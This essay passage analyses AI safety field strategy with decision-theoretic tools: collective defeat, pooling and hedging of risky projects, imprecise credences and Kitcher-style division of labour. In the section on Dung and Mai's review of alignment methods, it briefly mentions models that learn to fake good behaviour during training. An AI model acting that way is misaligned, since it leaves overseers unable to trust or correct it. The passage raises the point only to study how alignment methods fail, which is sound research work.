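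A group's preferences exhibit strong collective defeat if, in some decision where everyone assigns the same probabilities to the uncertain facts, every Nash equilibrium is statewise dominated by another combination of choices open to the group. Rio and Renzo's preferences meet this definition, because the only equilibrium is for both to choose Safe, and both choosing Risky is better whether the coin lands heads or tails.

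This can't happen to people who share the same values and probabilities and simply maximise expected value. The proof is short:

1. Such people assign the same expected value to every combination of choices.
2. Take a combination with the highest expected value available.
3. If one person departs from it while the others stay put, the result is another available combination, whose expected value can't be higher. So nobody wants to depart, and the combination is a Nash equilibrium.
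4. Nothing statewise dominates it, because anything that did would have a higher expected value.

The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but people may still settle on a worse one. Two friends who both prefer curry may meet at the pizza place because each expects the other to go there.

The proof also requires people to agree about more than their goals. Greaves and colleagues describe Hong and Liu, who care only about the number of lives saved and agree on every probability. Hong is averse to risk in the total, while Liu cares only about the average. Here are their options with figures filled in, heads first:

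| Lives saved | Liu does A | Liu does B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong does A | 50 or 150 | 2 or 202 |
| Hong does B | 96 | 48 or 148 |

Whatever Liu does, Hong prefers B because it narrows the spread of outcomes, even though it saves four fewer lives on average. Liu also prefers B, whatever Hong does, because it saves two more lives on average. They both do B, and two more people die than if both had done A. Greaves and colleagues leave open whether this means that pure benevolence requires one particular attitude to risk, or that they should narrow their definition to exclude the case. A field in which some people are much bolder than others could realistically face this problem, even if its members have goodwill toward each other.

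In her talk on the paper, Greaves raises the objection that things would go better only if both people acted differently at once, which no individual can bring about. This is a fair defence of Rio if he can't reach Renzo, but a weaker one of people who meet at the same conferences and apply to the same funders. Suppose one funder pays for both projects. Two Risky projects give her a contribution of 4 for certain, and two Safe ones give her 3, so she picks Risky even if she cares only about her own record. For the same reason, a group that is cautious only about its joint record is safe from strong collective defeat.

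### When the projects can do harm

At worst, Rio's and Renzo's Risky projects achieve nothing. A lab job or a pause campaign might leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. To see what pooling does then, imagine projects that each have an even chance of doing 5 units of good or 3 units of harm. The expected value of each is

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = +1.

Ten of these projects do net harm only if three or fewer succeed. Three successes and seven failures give 15 − 21 = −6, while four successes and six failures give 20 − 18 = +2. If the projects are independent, meaning that one project's result doesn't change the odds for the others, they do net harm about 17% of the time. The table compares that case with one in which all the projects succeed or fail together, and one in which they are independent but each success does 3 units of good and each failure does 5 units of harm.

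| Chance of net harm | +5 or −3, independent | +5 or −3, all together | +3 or −5, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 project | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 projects | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 100 projects | 0.6% | 50% | 99.4% |

Pooling bets makes the total result more likely to match the sign of their expected value, but it can't change that sign. A hundred independent projects will almost surely do good overall if each has an expected value of +1, and harm if each has −1. Somebody who thinks the average pause campaign does harm should therefore worry more about a hundred campaigns than about one, even if some of them will go well.

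When nobody knows whether a strategy does more good than harm on average, pooling many such bets could make net harm either very unlikely or very likely, and the field couldn't tell which. The campaign discussed earlier has a chance of success anywhere from 40% to 60%, with equal stakes either way, so its chance of harm has the same range. For a hundred independent campaigns that share the same unknown chance of success, the chance of net harm could be anywhere from about 2% to 97%.

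Pooling by itself also gives little assurance that the field has helped if the odds are as close to even as Karnofsky believes. If each project has a 50.5% chance of doing good, and the possible good and harm are equal in size, a thousand independent projects would have about a 61% chance of doing net good. Reaching 95% would take about 27,000 projects, far more than such a small field could run.

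### Samuelson's objection

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of losing any money at about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson still thought his colleague had made a mistake.

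His argument concerns people who maximise expected utility, which means that they weight the value to them of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose such a person is offered a hundred bets in a row and would refuse any one of them, however rich or poor the earlier bets had left him. He would turn down the hundredth. The ninety-ninth is then the last one he might take, so he would turn that down too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bet. He should therefore also refuse a package of all hundred bets.

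Some attitudes to a safety record work in just this way. Suppose a person gives a contribution of *d* units a penalty of e^(−0.2*d*), and wants the average penalty to be low. Doing nothing has a penalty of 1. One project that yields +5 or −3 has an average penalty of

½ × e^(−1) + ½ × e^(0.6) ≈ 1.095,

so she refuses it. For independent projects the average penalties multiply, and ten of them give 1.095¹⁰ ≈ 2.48. She likes the ten even less than the one, although they have an 83% chance of doing net good, because she gives so much weight to the unlikely results in which most of them go wrong.

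Samuelson warned in a note that his theorem covers only people who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach. Someone who would accept it if he were a little richer may reasonably accept a long series from the start. Ross (1999) argued in *Adding Risks* that accepting such a series can be consistent with expected utility theory. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, examines the same question for people who become less averse to a bet of a given size as they grow richer.

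A person who counts each unit of net harm double escapes the theorem in this way. For her, one project scores

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 × 3 = −0.5,

while two independent projects, which together yield +10, +2 or −6, score

0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 × 6 = +0.5.

She refuses one project but accepts two. Once she is 5 units ahead, a failure only reduces her gains, so she no longer counts it double. She refused the single project because she judged it by itself, and she would accept it if she judged her whole career at once.

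Stefánsson's more radical reply is to reject expected utility theory's treatment of risk. He shows that the strongest form of Samuelson's argument needs a principle called event-wise dominance. Applied to the coin tosses, it means that if you would prefer not to add another bet whatever the results of the earlier ones, you should also prefer not to add it before you know those results. People who think risk aversion can be rational tend to judge a gamble as a whole, by the spread of its possible outcomes, so they have independent grounds to reject the principle. Stefánsson concedes that, on this view, the same bet can look bad as a one-off and good as part of a lifetime's bets. A funder who reasoned this way might reject a pause campaign when it came up alone but approve it in a list of fifty grants, and she would need to explain why she should judge the list as a whole.

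### Sharing bets instead of adding them

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. Its owners reduce their risk by dividing the same ships among more people, so that each has a small stake in many voyages. Samuelson pointed out that anyone who maximises expected utility will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough.

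Sharing would have saved Rio and Renzo. If each had counted half of both Risky projects as his own, each would have had a contribution of 2 for certain, against 1.5 from both choosing Safe. It also wins over the person who refused any number of whole projects. A one-tenth share in each of ten independent projects gives her an average penalty of

(½ × e^(−0.1) + ½ × e^(0.06))¹⁰ ≈ 0.85,

which is better than the 1 for doing nothing. So ten people with her attitude could each refuse to run a project, refuse to take responsibility for all ten, and happily contribute a tenth of the money to a joint fund that pays for them.

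The fund, however, divides only credit and blame. When a ship with a hundred owners sinks, each loses a hundredth of its value. If AI causes a catastrophe, everyone suffers the full harm, however many people paid for the project that made it more likely. Sharing therefore helps people who hesitate because of their own record, but not people who worry about the size of the harm.

Most people who worry about the world's fate should not need pooling to accept a good bet. 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012) explains why a donor can often treat a guaranteed gift of $1,000 as worth no more than a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. A tenth vaccine helps a tenth child as much as the first helped the first child, whereas a tenth pair of shoes does its owner little good. By the same reasoning, a person who can run one small project with an expected value of +1 should do so without waiting for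 ninety-nine others. A hundred such projects have a hundred times the expected value of one, whether or not they are independent. Pooling makes the result more predictable, but that matters much less to the world than to the person who would otherwise have a failure on her record.

The donor's reasoning assumes that the gifts are small compared with the cause. A local protest is small enough, but an international pause that changed the course of AI development would be too large, and so would a decision by the largest funder to put most of its money behind one company's safety work. With bets that large, it can be reasonable to be cautious about the outcome itself, and the field may have only one or two of them to pool.

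### Bets that depend on the same facts

Safety projects may tend to succeed or fail together, because many depend on how fiercely companies and countries compete, how politicians respond and how hard AI turns out to be to align. If so, having many projects gives much less protection than their number suggests.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, study this for the technical methods. Many safety researchers rely on defence in depth, which means having several protections so that a disaster happens only if they all fail. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail once in ten billion times. If they always failed together, the chance of disaster would be 10%, the same as with one method.

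Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The methods that need few extra resources and fit easily into current training share most of their weaknesses. These include training on human judgments, training on judgments by another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three might fail if models learn early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it. Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair because they would mostly fail in different conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. However, six of the seven methods depend on models safely applying what they learn in alignment training to new situations.

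These are judgments about methods, several of which nobody has yet used on a leading model, so they don't show how often the methods would fail together. They do support Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one whose weaknesses other methods share. This is a better argument for variety than pooling separate gains and losses, which only makes the total more predictable. When one working protection is enough, adding a different kind also raises the expected value of the whole collection.

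But the argument assumes that a protection that fails does no damage to the others. Suppose the field has two independent protections that each fail 10% of the time, so that both fail 1% of the time. Someone proposes a third strategy. There is an even chance that it works as another protection of the same quality, which would cut the risk to 0.1%. There is also an even chance that it backfires and doubles the failure rate of the other two, which would raise the risk to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The average is

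0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.05%,

about twice the risk of leaving the strategy out. A pause campaign that turned politicians against all AI regulation could have this effect on governance work.

Competition also links technical work to politics. Dung and Mai think that the two methods with the fewest weaknesses would sacrifice so much performance or require so much labour that companies afraid of falling behind are unlikely to use them. They suggest that publicly funded projects might, and they consider political action central to making anyone willing to accept such drawbacks for the sake of safety. If nobody is willing, a safety researcher inside a company can convince colleagues on the technical question without changing the company's decision, and a pause campaign can win public sympathy without getting an agreement. Public opinion is another link, because a protest group and a careful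 policy institute may both lose influence after the same election if voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause.

The number of projects is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent bets. In the earlier example, a hundred projects each yield +5 or −3. If they fall into five groups of twenty, and the projects in each group all succeed or fail together, the field has made only five independent bets, and the chance of net harm rises from 0.6% to about 19%.

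A weaker connection can be just as stubborn. Suppose that one fact about the world, such as how much competition governments will tolerate, has an even chance of being favourable. Each project succeeds 70% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it isn't, and apart from that the projects are independent. The chance of net harm is 50% for one project, 33% for ten and 47% for a hundred, and it moves towards 50% as the number grows. Ten projects leave some room for luck to rescue the field in an unfavourable world. A hundred leave almost none, because a project that succeeds only 30% of the time has a negative expected value:

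0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6.

The break-even chance of success is 37.5%. If each project's chance would stay above that even in the unfavourable world, running enough projects makes net harm unlikely. If it would fall below that there, adding more projects of the same kind still leaves the field exposed to the risk that the world is unfavourable.

The same fact can help one strategy and hurt another. If alignment turns out to be easy, safety staff at AI companies may solve the problem in time, and a long pause might delay the benefits for little gain. If it turns out to be very hard, the same staff may have helped to build something nobody can control, and a pause might have been necessary. Lab engagement and pause campaigns would then be closer to Rio's and Renzo's two Risky projects than to ships on separate routes. But Rio and Renzo knew exactly what would result from each side of the coin,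 and the field does not have that knowledge about its strategies.

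## Can strategies of unknown sign be combined into a mix that is good on every view?

Hedging means combining strategies so that one does well where the other does badly. A kiosk that sells umbrellas and ice cream makes money in any weather, and its owner doesn't need to know the chance of rain. Pooling independent bets requires more knowledge, because a hundred bets reliably do good only if the average bet does good. Hedging might therefore help the AI safety field with strategies whose chance of success nobody can estimate well, provided they fail in different circumstances.

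### Three doubtful projects

Michael St. Jules, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a mix can look good on every view a person finds plausible even if each part of it might do harm. He gave a small example in reply to JKM's *Against philanthropic diversification* (2022), an essay that tells donors to choose a single charity. Suppose a donor is torn between two moral views, A and B, and can't convert one view's units of value into the other's. One project is worth 4 on view A and −1 on view B. Another is worth −1 on A and 4 on B. A cautious project is worth 1 on both. The cautious project looks like the safe choice, but splitting the money equally between the two lopsided ones yields

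½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5

on either view.

JKM was not persuaded, and would be indifferent between backing either lopsided project alone and backing any mix of the two. That makes sense if the donor gives each view a 50% chance and measures both on one scale, because each project then has an expected value of 1.5. St. Jules doubts that such a scale always exists. He thinks that without one, backing a single project is unfair to the view on which it does harm.

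His longer example has three projects and three groups of beneficiaries. An anti-poverty project helps people, but it may harm farmed animals by letting families buy more meat, and its effects on wild animals could be good or bad. The other two projects help farmed animals and wild animals respectively, and their side effects are also uncertain. Each range in the table shows the expected values the donor finds plausible, and units may differ between columns.

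| | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty project, 1 unit of money | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed-animal project, 1 unit | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Wild-animal project, 1 unit | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| All three in the ratio 1:4:5, 10 units | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Every project might harm somebody, so none of them is clearly better than doing nothing. The mix is. Its worst results for the three groups are

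people: 100 − 4 × 10 − 5 × 10 = 10

farmed animals: −300 + 4 × 100 − 5 × 10 = 50

wild animals: −50 − 4 × 100 + 5 × 100 = 50.

Any two of the projects, in any ratio, would still leave at least one group facing possible harm. St. Jules expects to find mixes in practice that are good on every view, because people pick a project for being unusually good at one thing, not for being unusually bad at another. Campaigns to improve conditions on farms, for example, probably prevent more animal suffering per dollar than health charities cause.

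### If the columns add up

One reader objected that the mix is unnecessary if the donor can add up the columns. Suppose a unit of value is worth the same in all three. In the worst case the poverty project is then worth 100 − 300 − 50 = −250, the farmed-animal project −10, and the wild-animal project 80. The worst case for the mix is

1 × (−250) + 4 × (−10) + 5 × 80 = 110.

A sum like this can be positive only if at least one of its projects has a positive worst case, which makes that project safe by itself. Spending all ten units on wild animals guarantees the donor at least 800, far more than the mix does.

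St. Jules accepted the point for donors who know how to weigh the groups against each other, but many don't. If a unit of value for people counts ten times as much as a unit for animals, the worst cases become 650 for the poverty project, −100 for the farmed-animal project and −10 for the wild-animal project, so the poverty project becomes the safe choice. For a donor who can't decide between the two weightings, no single project is safe on both, but the mix is positive on both.

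St. Jules also pointed out that his table treats the effects of different projects as unrelated, so that every worst case could happen at once. Real projects may depend on the same facts. For example, two projects could each have an expected value anywhere from −1 to 2, but always add up to 1, so that if one is worth −1, the other is worth 2. He thought it unrealistic for the uncertainty to cancel out exactly, but wondered whether the total value of linked projects could at least stay above zero.

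### Lab engagement and a pause campaign

Lab engagement and pause campaigns might be linked in this way. Suppose that everything depends on whether anyone can slow the race to build more powerful AI. If slowing it is impossible, safety staff inside the companies may be the best protection available, and a pause campaign wastes goodwill. If slowing it is possible, a campaign may win valuable time, while lab engagement helps the companies go faster. The figures here are invented:

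| | Slowing is impossible | Slowing is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lab engagement | +3 | −2 |
| Pause campaign | −2 | +3 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

Let *p* be the probability that slowing the race is impossible. The expected values are

lab engagement: 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

pause campaign: −2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 5*p*.

If we know only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.8, each strategy is worth somewhere between −1 and 2, so we can't tell whether either is better than doing nothing. The two together are worth 1 whatever *p* is. As in the animal example, at least one strategy is good by itself at any given *p*, but neither is good throughout the range.

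The pair also appeals to people with definite, opposed opinions. Someone who puts *p* at 0.8 values lab engagement at 2 and the campaign at −1, and someone who puts it at 0.2 does the reverse. Each would rather drop the strategy they dislike, but both prefer the pair to having neither strategy.

The proportions matter too. With these figures, the mix has a positive expected value across the whole range of *p* only if lab engagement gets between one third and two thirds of the effort. If it gets four fifths and *p* is 0.2, each unit of effort is worth

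0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4.

A small protest group therefore does little to hedge a field that sends almost everyone to the companies.

The hedge also requires the two uncertainties to be linked, so that one strategy does well when the other does badly. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, considers a donor with $200 and two charities, each of which does either 1 or 2 units of good per $100. For each charity, the donor thinks the probability of the better result could be 25% or 75%, so giving everything to one charity has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5. If the donor knows that one charity's probability must be 25% whenever the other's is 75%, splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3. If the two probabilities are unrelated, both could be low or both high, and the split's expected value could still be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5.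 Similarly, if lab engagement and pause campaigns depended on unrelated unknowns, the pair could be worth anywhere from −2 to 4.

### People who choose separately

A hedge that needs two people may not happen if each thinks only about their own part. Greaves and colleagues show this with the two urns from the ambiguity aversion example. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball from each urn, and Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives. A win on the unknown urn does slightly more good, say the equivalent of saving 10.5 lives.

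Suppose each woman thinks her chance of winning on the unknown urn lies between 40% and 60%, and gives three quarters of the weight to the worst figure. She values that bet at

0.25 × 0.6 × 10.5 + 0.75 × 0.4 × 10.5 ≈ 4.7,

compared with 5 for the known urn. So both women choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins, and they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and the result would have been worth 10.5 lives for certain. As with Rio and Renzo, the uncertainty that put them off was only about their own contributions.

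With the same weighting, lab engagement alone scores

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25,

and so does a pause campaign alone. A person who is cautious about her own contribution stays out of both, even if somebody else has already taken up one of them. A person who is cautious about the field's total contribution won't go first, but she has a good reason to go second, because adding the missing strategy raises the field's score from −0.25 to 1.

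Under the maximality rule, she doesn't have this reason. Lab engagement alone is worth between −1 and 2, depending on *p*. Adding a campaign makes the total exactly 1, which is better at some values of *p* and worse at others. On this rule, having both strategies is clearly better than having neither, but not clearly better than having only one.

### Refusing both bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue against imprecise credences altogether. Someone offers you the bets in quick succession on, for example, whether it will rain tomorrow. You know in advance that you will get both offers and that your opinion about the rain won't change in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. These payoffs are five times those for lab engagement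 and pause campaigns. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

Elga thinks it can be rational to take only one of the bets. If you are confident that it will rain, Bet B alone is more attractive. But he thinks refusing both is irrational, because you are certain to end up $5 worse off than if you had taken both. A person with a precise probability never refuses both, since at least one of the bets always has a positive expected value. But if your probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%, many proposed decision rules make each bet optional and so allow you to refuse both. Always using the midpoint of the range, here 45%, would avoid this. Elga replies that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to require anyone to bet as though it did.

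*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) defends imprecise credences. It argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of choices. In 2026 the dispute resumed under Grilo's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a post that summarises and endorses Elga's paper. One proposal is that a person who has refused Bet A must then accept Bet B. Elga objects that if she cares only about money, her earlier refusal changes nothing that matters to her, because Bet B offers the same gains and losses either way. St. Jules suggested that she should accept Bet A at the start. If she refuses it, she may go on to refuse Bet B as well and end up with neither.

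This seems right for one person who will receive both offers, but in the AI safety field the offers usually go to different people. An engineer who joins a company ensures that the field has at least one of the two strategies, but the guaranteed gain comes only if somebody else starts a campaign. Until then, the field has only lab engagement, which may be doing harm. Elga's argument is therefore a reason against leaving out both strategies, but not against keeping just one.

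### When the hedge fails

The case for the pair weakens once someone has a precise value for *p*. Suppose the field has two units of effort to spend, and a second unit on a strategy does as much as the first:

| Probability that slowing is impossible | Lab engagement only | One unit on each | Pause campaign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
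| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

The even split's expected value is always halfway between those of the two extremes, so the better extreme is at least as good as the split. Anyone who thinks rational people must have precise probabilities, and who cares only about expected value, should therefore put everything into one strategy unless *p* is exactly 0.5.

Returns may diminish, since a tenth safety researcher on the same team probably adds less than the first did. This can justify spreading effort across several good strategies, but not adding a strategy whose expected value is negative, because doing nothing would be better.

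The two strategies could also interfere with each other enough to make the pair harmful. Campaigners who denounce a company may make its managers distrust their own safety staff, and those staff may make the company look responsible enough to escape a pause. If this interference lowers the pair's value by 1.5, the pair is certain to do harm, because its value falls from 1 to −0.5 whatever *p* is. Even without interference, the pair is harmful if the strategies' harms are larger than their gains. For example, if each strategy does +2 in its favourable case and −3 in the other, the pair's value is −1 whatever *p* is. Pairing the strategies removes the need to estimate *p*, but the field still has to estimate gains, harms and interference, which may be just as uncertain.

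There may also be a possibility in which both strategies do harm. Perhaps governments would have reached a quiet agreement on AI, and publicity of any kind turns the issue into a partisan fight. Suppose each strategy is worth −2 in that case, and let *q* be its probability. The pair is then worth

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−4) = 1 − 5*q*,

which is positive only if *q* is below 20%. If the evidence allows any value of *q* from 0 to 40%, the pair is worth between −1 and 1, and the field is back where it started.

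A mix can only hedge against possibilities that somebody has listed, and DiGiovanni is surely right that there are effects nobody has thought of. This is probably the most serious difficulty for real strategies. Assuming that the unlisted effects cancel out does not help, because the same assumption would have settled the sign of each strategy without a hedge.

Hedging also doesn't help someone who refuses a strategy because of a duty not to cause harm. If joining an AI company breaks that duty, it does so even if the person also funds a pause campaign.

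### The case for giving to one cause

The economist Steven Landsburg argues against splitting donations in *Giving your all* (1997). If you give $100 to the aid charity CARE, he reasons, you have judged that it is the best use of $100. Your gift is too small to noticeably reduce world hunger, so the same judgment should decide where your next $100 goes. Suppose you plan to give to CARE today and to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, and a stranger tells you that he is giving $100 to CARE. You probably wouldn't respond by skipping CARE and giving to the cancer society instead. But if his $100 doesn't make CARE less urgent, yours doesn't either. Landsburg concludes that people who split their gifts care about their own satisfaction.

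*The one charity theorem* puts this into mathematics. Suppose the good done depends smoothly on the amount each charity receives, and write the donor's gifts as *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. For a small donor, the total good is approximately

a constant + *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + …,

where each *s* is the good done by one more dollar to that charity. The donor maximises this sum by giving everything to the charity with the largest *s*, and an exact tie is extremely unlikely.

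According to Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?*, uncertainty doesn't change the advice not to split donations. If one lottery ticket has a 60% chance of winning and another has 50%, the first is the better purchase every time. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also argues that we should reject risk aversion when other people's welfare is at stake and maximise their expected welfare. He limits the advice to simplified cases and allows that a donor may have good reasons to split in more realistic ones.

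These arguments are convincing when the donor can at least guess which option is best. They don't settle what to do when the evidence leaves *p* anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, because she then has no best guess to act on again with the next $100. Landsburg would presumably answer that anyone who gives the first $100 has made a guess, whether she admits it or not. Elga and his critics disagree about this same question.

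### Whose mix should it be?

St. Jules thinks rationality requires us to reject a mix if some alternative is better on at least one plausible view and worse on none. He also recommends choosing a mix that is better than doing nothing on every plausible view, but he calls this more of a personal preference. This second rule treats doing nothing as special, which is hard to justify for someone who cares only about results.

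He also asks whether individuals or a community should apply these rules. If a community has to be sure of doing more good than harm, some members should work on whatever the others might be damaging. But St. Jules doubts that communities matter fundamentally here. He thinks moral reasons belong either to a particular person or to everyone, and that an arbitrary group in between matters only because its members can usefully cooperate.

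One person can sometimes hedge alone. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Catalina's ability to improve government policy after an election will be proportional to how well she knows the winners. She has to build the relationship before the vote, when nobody can say how likely either party is to win. If she divides her time equally between the parties, she will have the same influence whoever wins. A donor can similarly divide money between lab engagement and a pause campaign, but an engineer can hardly work inside a company and campaign against it at the same time.

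Catalina's even split makes her own influence certain, but it may not be the best protection for the country. If one party would govern much worse than the other, someone who mainly fears a bad outcome would spend all her time on that party, because that is where her influence would matter most. The AI example can work out the same way. Suppose the world is 10 units worse off if slowing the race is impossible. With *p* between 0.2 and 0.8, the state of the world has an expected value of

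- between −8 and −2 if the field does nothing
- between −7 and −1 if it spends one unit on each strategy
- exactly −4 if it spends both units on lab engagement.

Someone who wants to avoid the worst figure would choose lab engagement alone. The even split removes all uncertainty about the field's contribution but leaves uncertainty about the world unchanged.

People who want to hedge the overall result should also look at what everyone else is doing. Buchak points out that if others are giving at least $200 more to one charity than to another equally promising one, a risk-averse donor with $200 should give all of it to the neglected charity, to hedge "our" bet. This donor passes Landsburg's test, because a stranger's gift would change her mind. Giving What We Can reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that the world needs a variety of approaches, so each donor should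 count a charity's contribution to that variety as part of its value, and then give everything to the best charity. A hedged field can therefore consist of people who each work on only one thing.

Filling gaps works only if people can see one another's choices. David Manheim, commenting on JKM's essay, warned that advice to pick a single charity can fail when many donors choose in similar ways without coordinating and the best charity can use only so much money. The same could happen with gap-filling. If a hundred donors notice that pause campaigns are short of money and all move their donations in the same month, the field will be as lopsided as before, in the opposite direction.

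## Does trying many strategies show the field which ones work?

To design a good hedge, a field needs some idea of how much good and harm each strategy does. One way to find out is to have some people pursue each strategy, so that everyone can watch the results and move towards whatever works. Philosophers of science have developed this argument with mathematical models of researchers who choose between rival methods.

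### Chemists who all agree

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess at the structure and build models. They all use X-rays, because everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance that way. But they still haven't found the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

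Kitcher assumes that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it and then levels off. One of his formulas is

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *n* is the number of people, *p* is the chance of success with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple he also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up.

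Suppose there are ten chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. If all ten use X-rays, their chance of success is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 0.43.

If six use X-rays and four build models, it is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−1.2)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.51.

Each chemist chose the better method, so they all worked on the same one. The group would have done better by splitting up between the two methods. Splitting up is better when there are many people, when a method's chance of success rises quickly with effort, or when one method is only slightly more promising than the other.

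Splitting people across many strategies isn't always worthwhile. Some methods achieve little until enough people join. Kitcher finds that if the whole workforce is barely enough to realise the potential of one such method, everyone should join the more promising one. AI safety is a small field, so this could apply to strategies that need a large organisation or a mass movement.

Selfish chemists may do better as a group than high-minded ones. Suppose each wants a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten work on X-rays, each has about a 4.3% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to model-building alone has a 5.4% chance, so one switches. A second also gains by switching, but a third would not. That leaves eight chemists on X-rays and two on models, with about a 50% chance that the group succeeds.

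Real scientists compete for something similar under the priority rule, the custom of giving credit for a discovery only to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this apparently harsh custom helps to spread scientists efficiently across research programmes. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, explain that scientists in his model weigh a programme's odds of success against the credit they could expect from it, so they don't all choose the one most likely to succeed.

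This works only if people can tell who has succeeded. Rubin and Schneider object that the priority rule, which credits whoever makes a discovery first, relies on individual scientists to give out credit, and they often don't know who came first. For example, James Sakoda published computer models of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, but the best-known model is named after Schelling. Romero (2017) adds in *Novelty versus Replicability* that the case for the priority rule assumes other researchers could reproduce the findings, while the rule discourages them from checking. Success is even harder to judge in AI safety, because people win jobs, grants and reputations long before anyone knows whether their work prevented a catastrophe.

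### Giving up too early

For much of the twentieth century, doctors treated stomach ulcers as a problem of excess acid. Some researchers had suspected bacteria since the 1870s, but in 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded almost everyone to drop the idea. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported that bacteria did live there, and doctors now treat most of these ulcers with antibiotics.

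Each researcher who gave up on bacteria was responding sensibly to a large and careful study, but it was a problem that they all did so at once. Kevin Zollman has argued that a group may do better when its members ignore some of each other's results, or cling to their favourite theories, because a good idea with bad early results then gets a longer trial. But the variety has to end at some point, and people who are both stubborn and badly informed may go on disagreeing long after the evidence could have settled the matter.

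*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) makes the contrast between individuals and groups precise. It models researchers who repeatedly choose among the same options. Each option has a fixed chance of success that nobody knows, and each researcher sees her own results and those of her closest colleagues. A way of choosing counts as good if her chance of picking a best option approaches certainty as she keeps choosing.

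A method that is good for one person can fail in a group. Suppose a researcher usually takes the option that has done best so far, but at step *n* tries one at random with probability 1/*n*. The expected number of random trials is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which grows without limit, so she never stops exploring. Now put her in a group of three, and suppose that having two colleagues to learn from makes her explore less, with probability 1/*n*². The expected number is then

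1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64.

All three together can expect to make about five random trials, ever. If those trials happen to make the best option look bad, the group may never return to it. This can happen because they explore less when more evidence is coming in, which is normally sensible.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose each researcher has a favourite option, tries it from time to time, and otherwise takes whatever has done best so far. A researcher working alone may get stuck on a poor option, because she only ever tries her favourite and the current leader. In a group where every option is somebody's favourite, someone keeps trying the best one, and news of its success spreads. This depends on researchers switching when another option does better. A field made up of people who would never abandon lab engagement and people who would never abandon a pause campaign has variety,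 but its members don't use the results to choose between strategies.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove a limit to this independence. If each person's method would find a best option whatever group she was in, a group of such people will find one too.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of claims that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. They argue that we can understand information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them, as a kind of cooperation. Something similar seems true of strategies. Someone who takes up an unpopular strategy so that colleagues can learn from the result isn't being irrational, because she is counting a benefit beyond the strategy's direct effects. Kitcher calls scientists altruistically rational when they pursue a theory they think inferior because doing so helps the community reach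 its goal.

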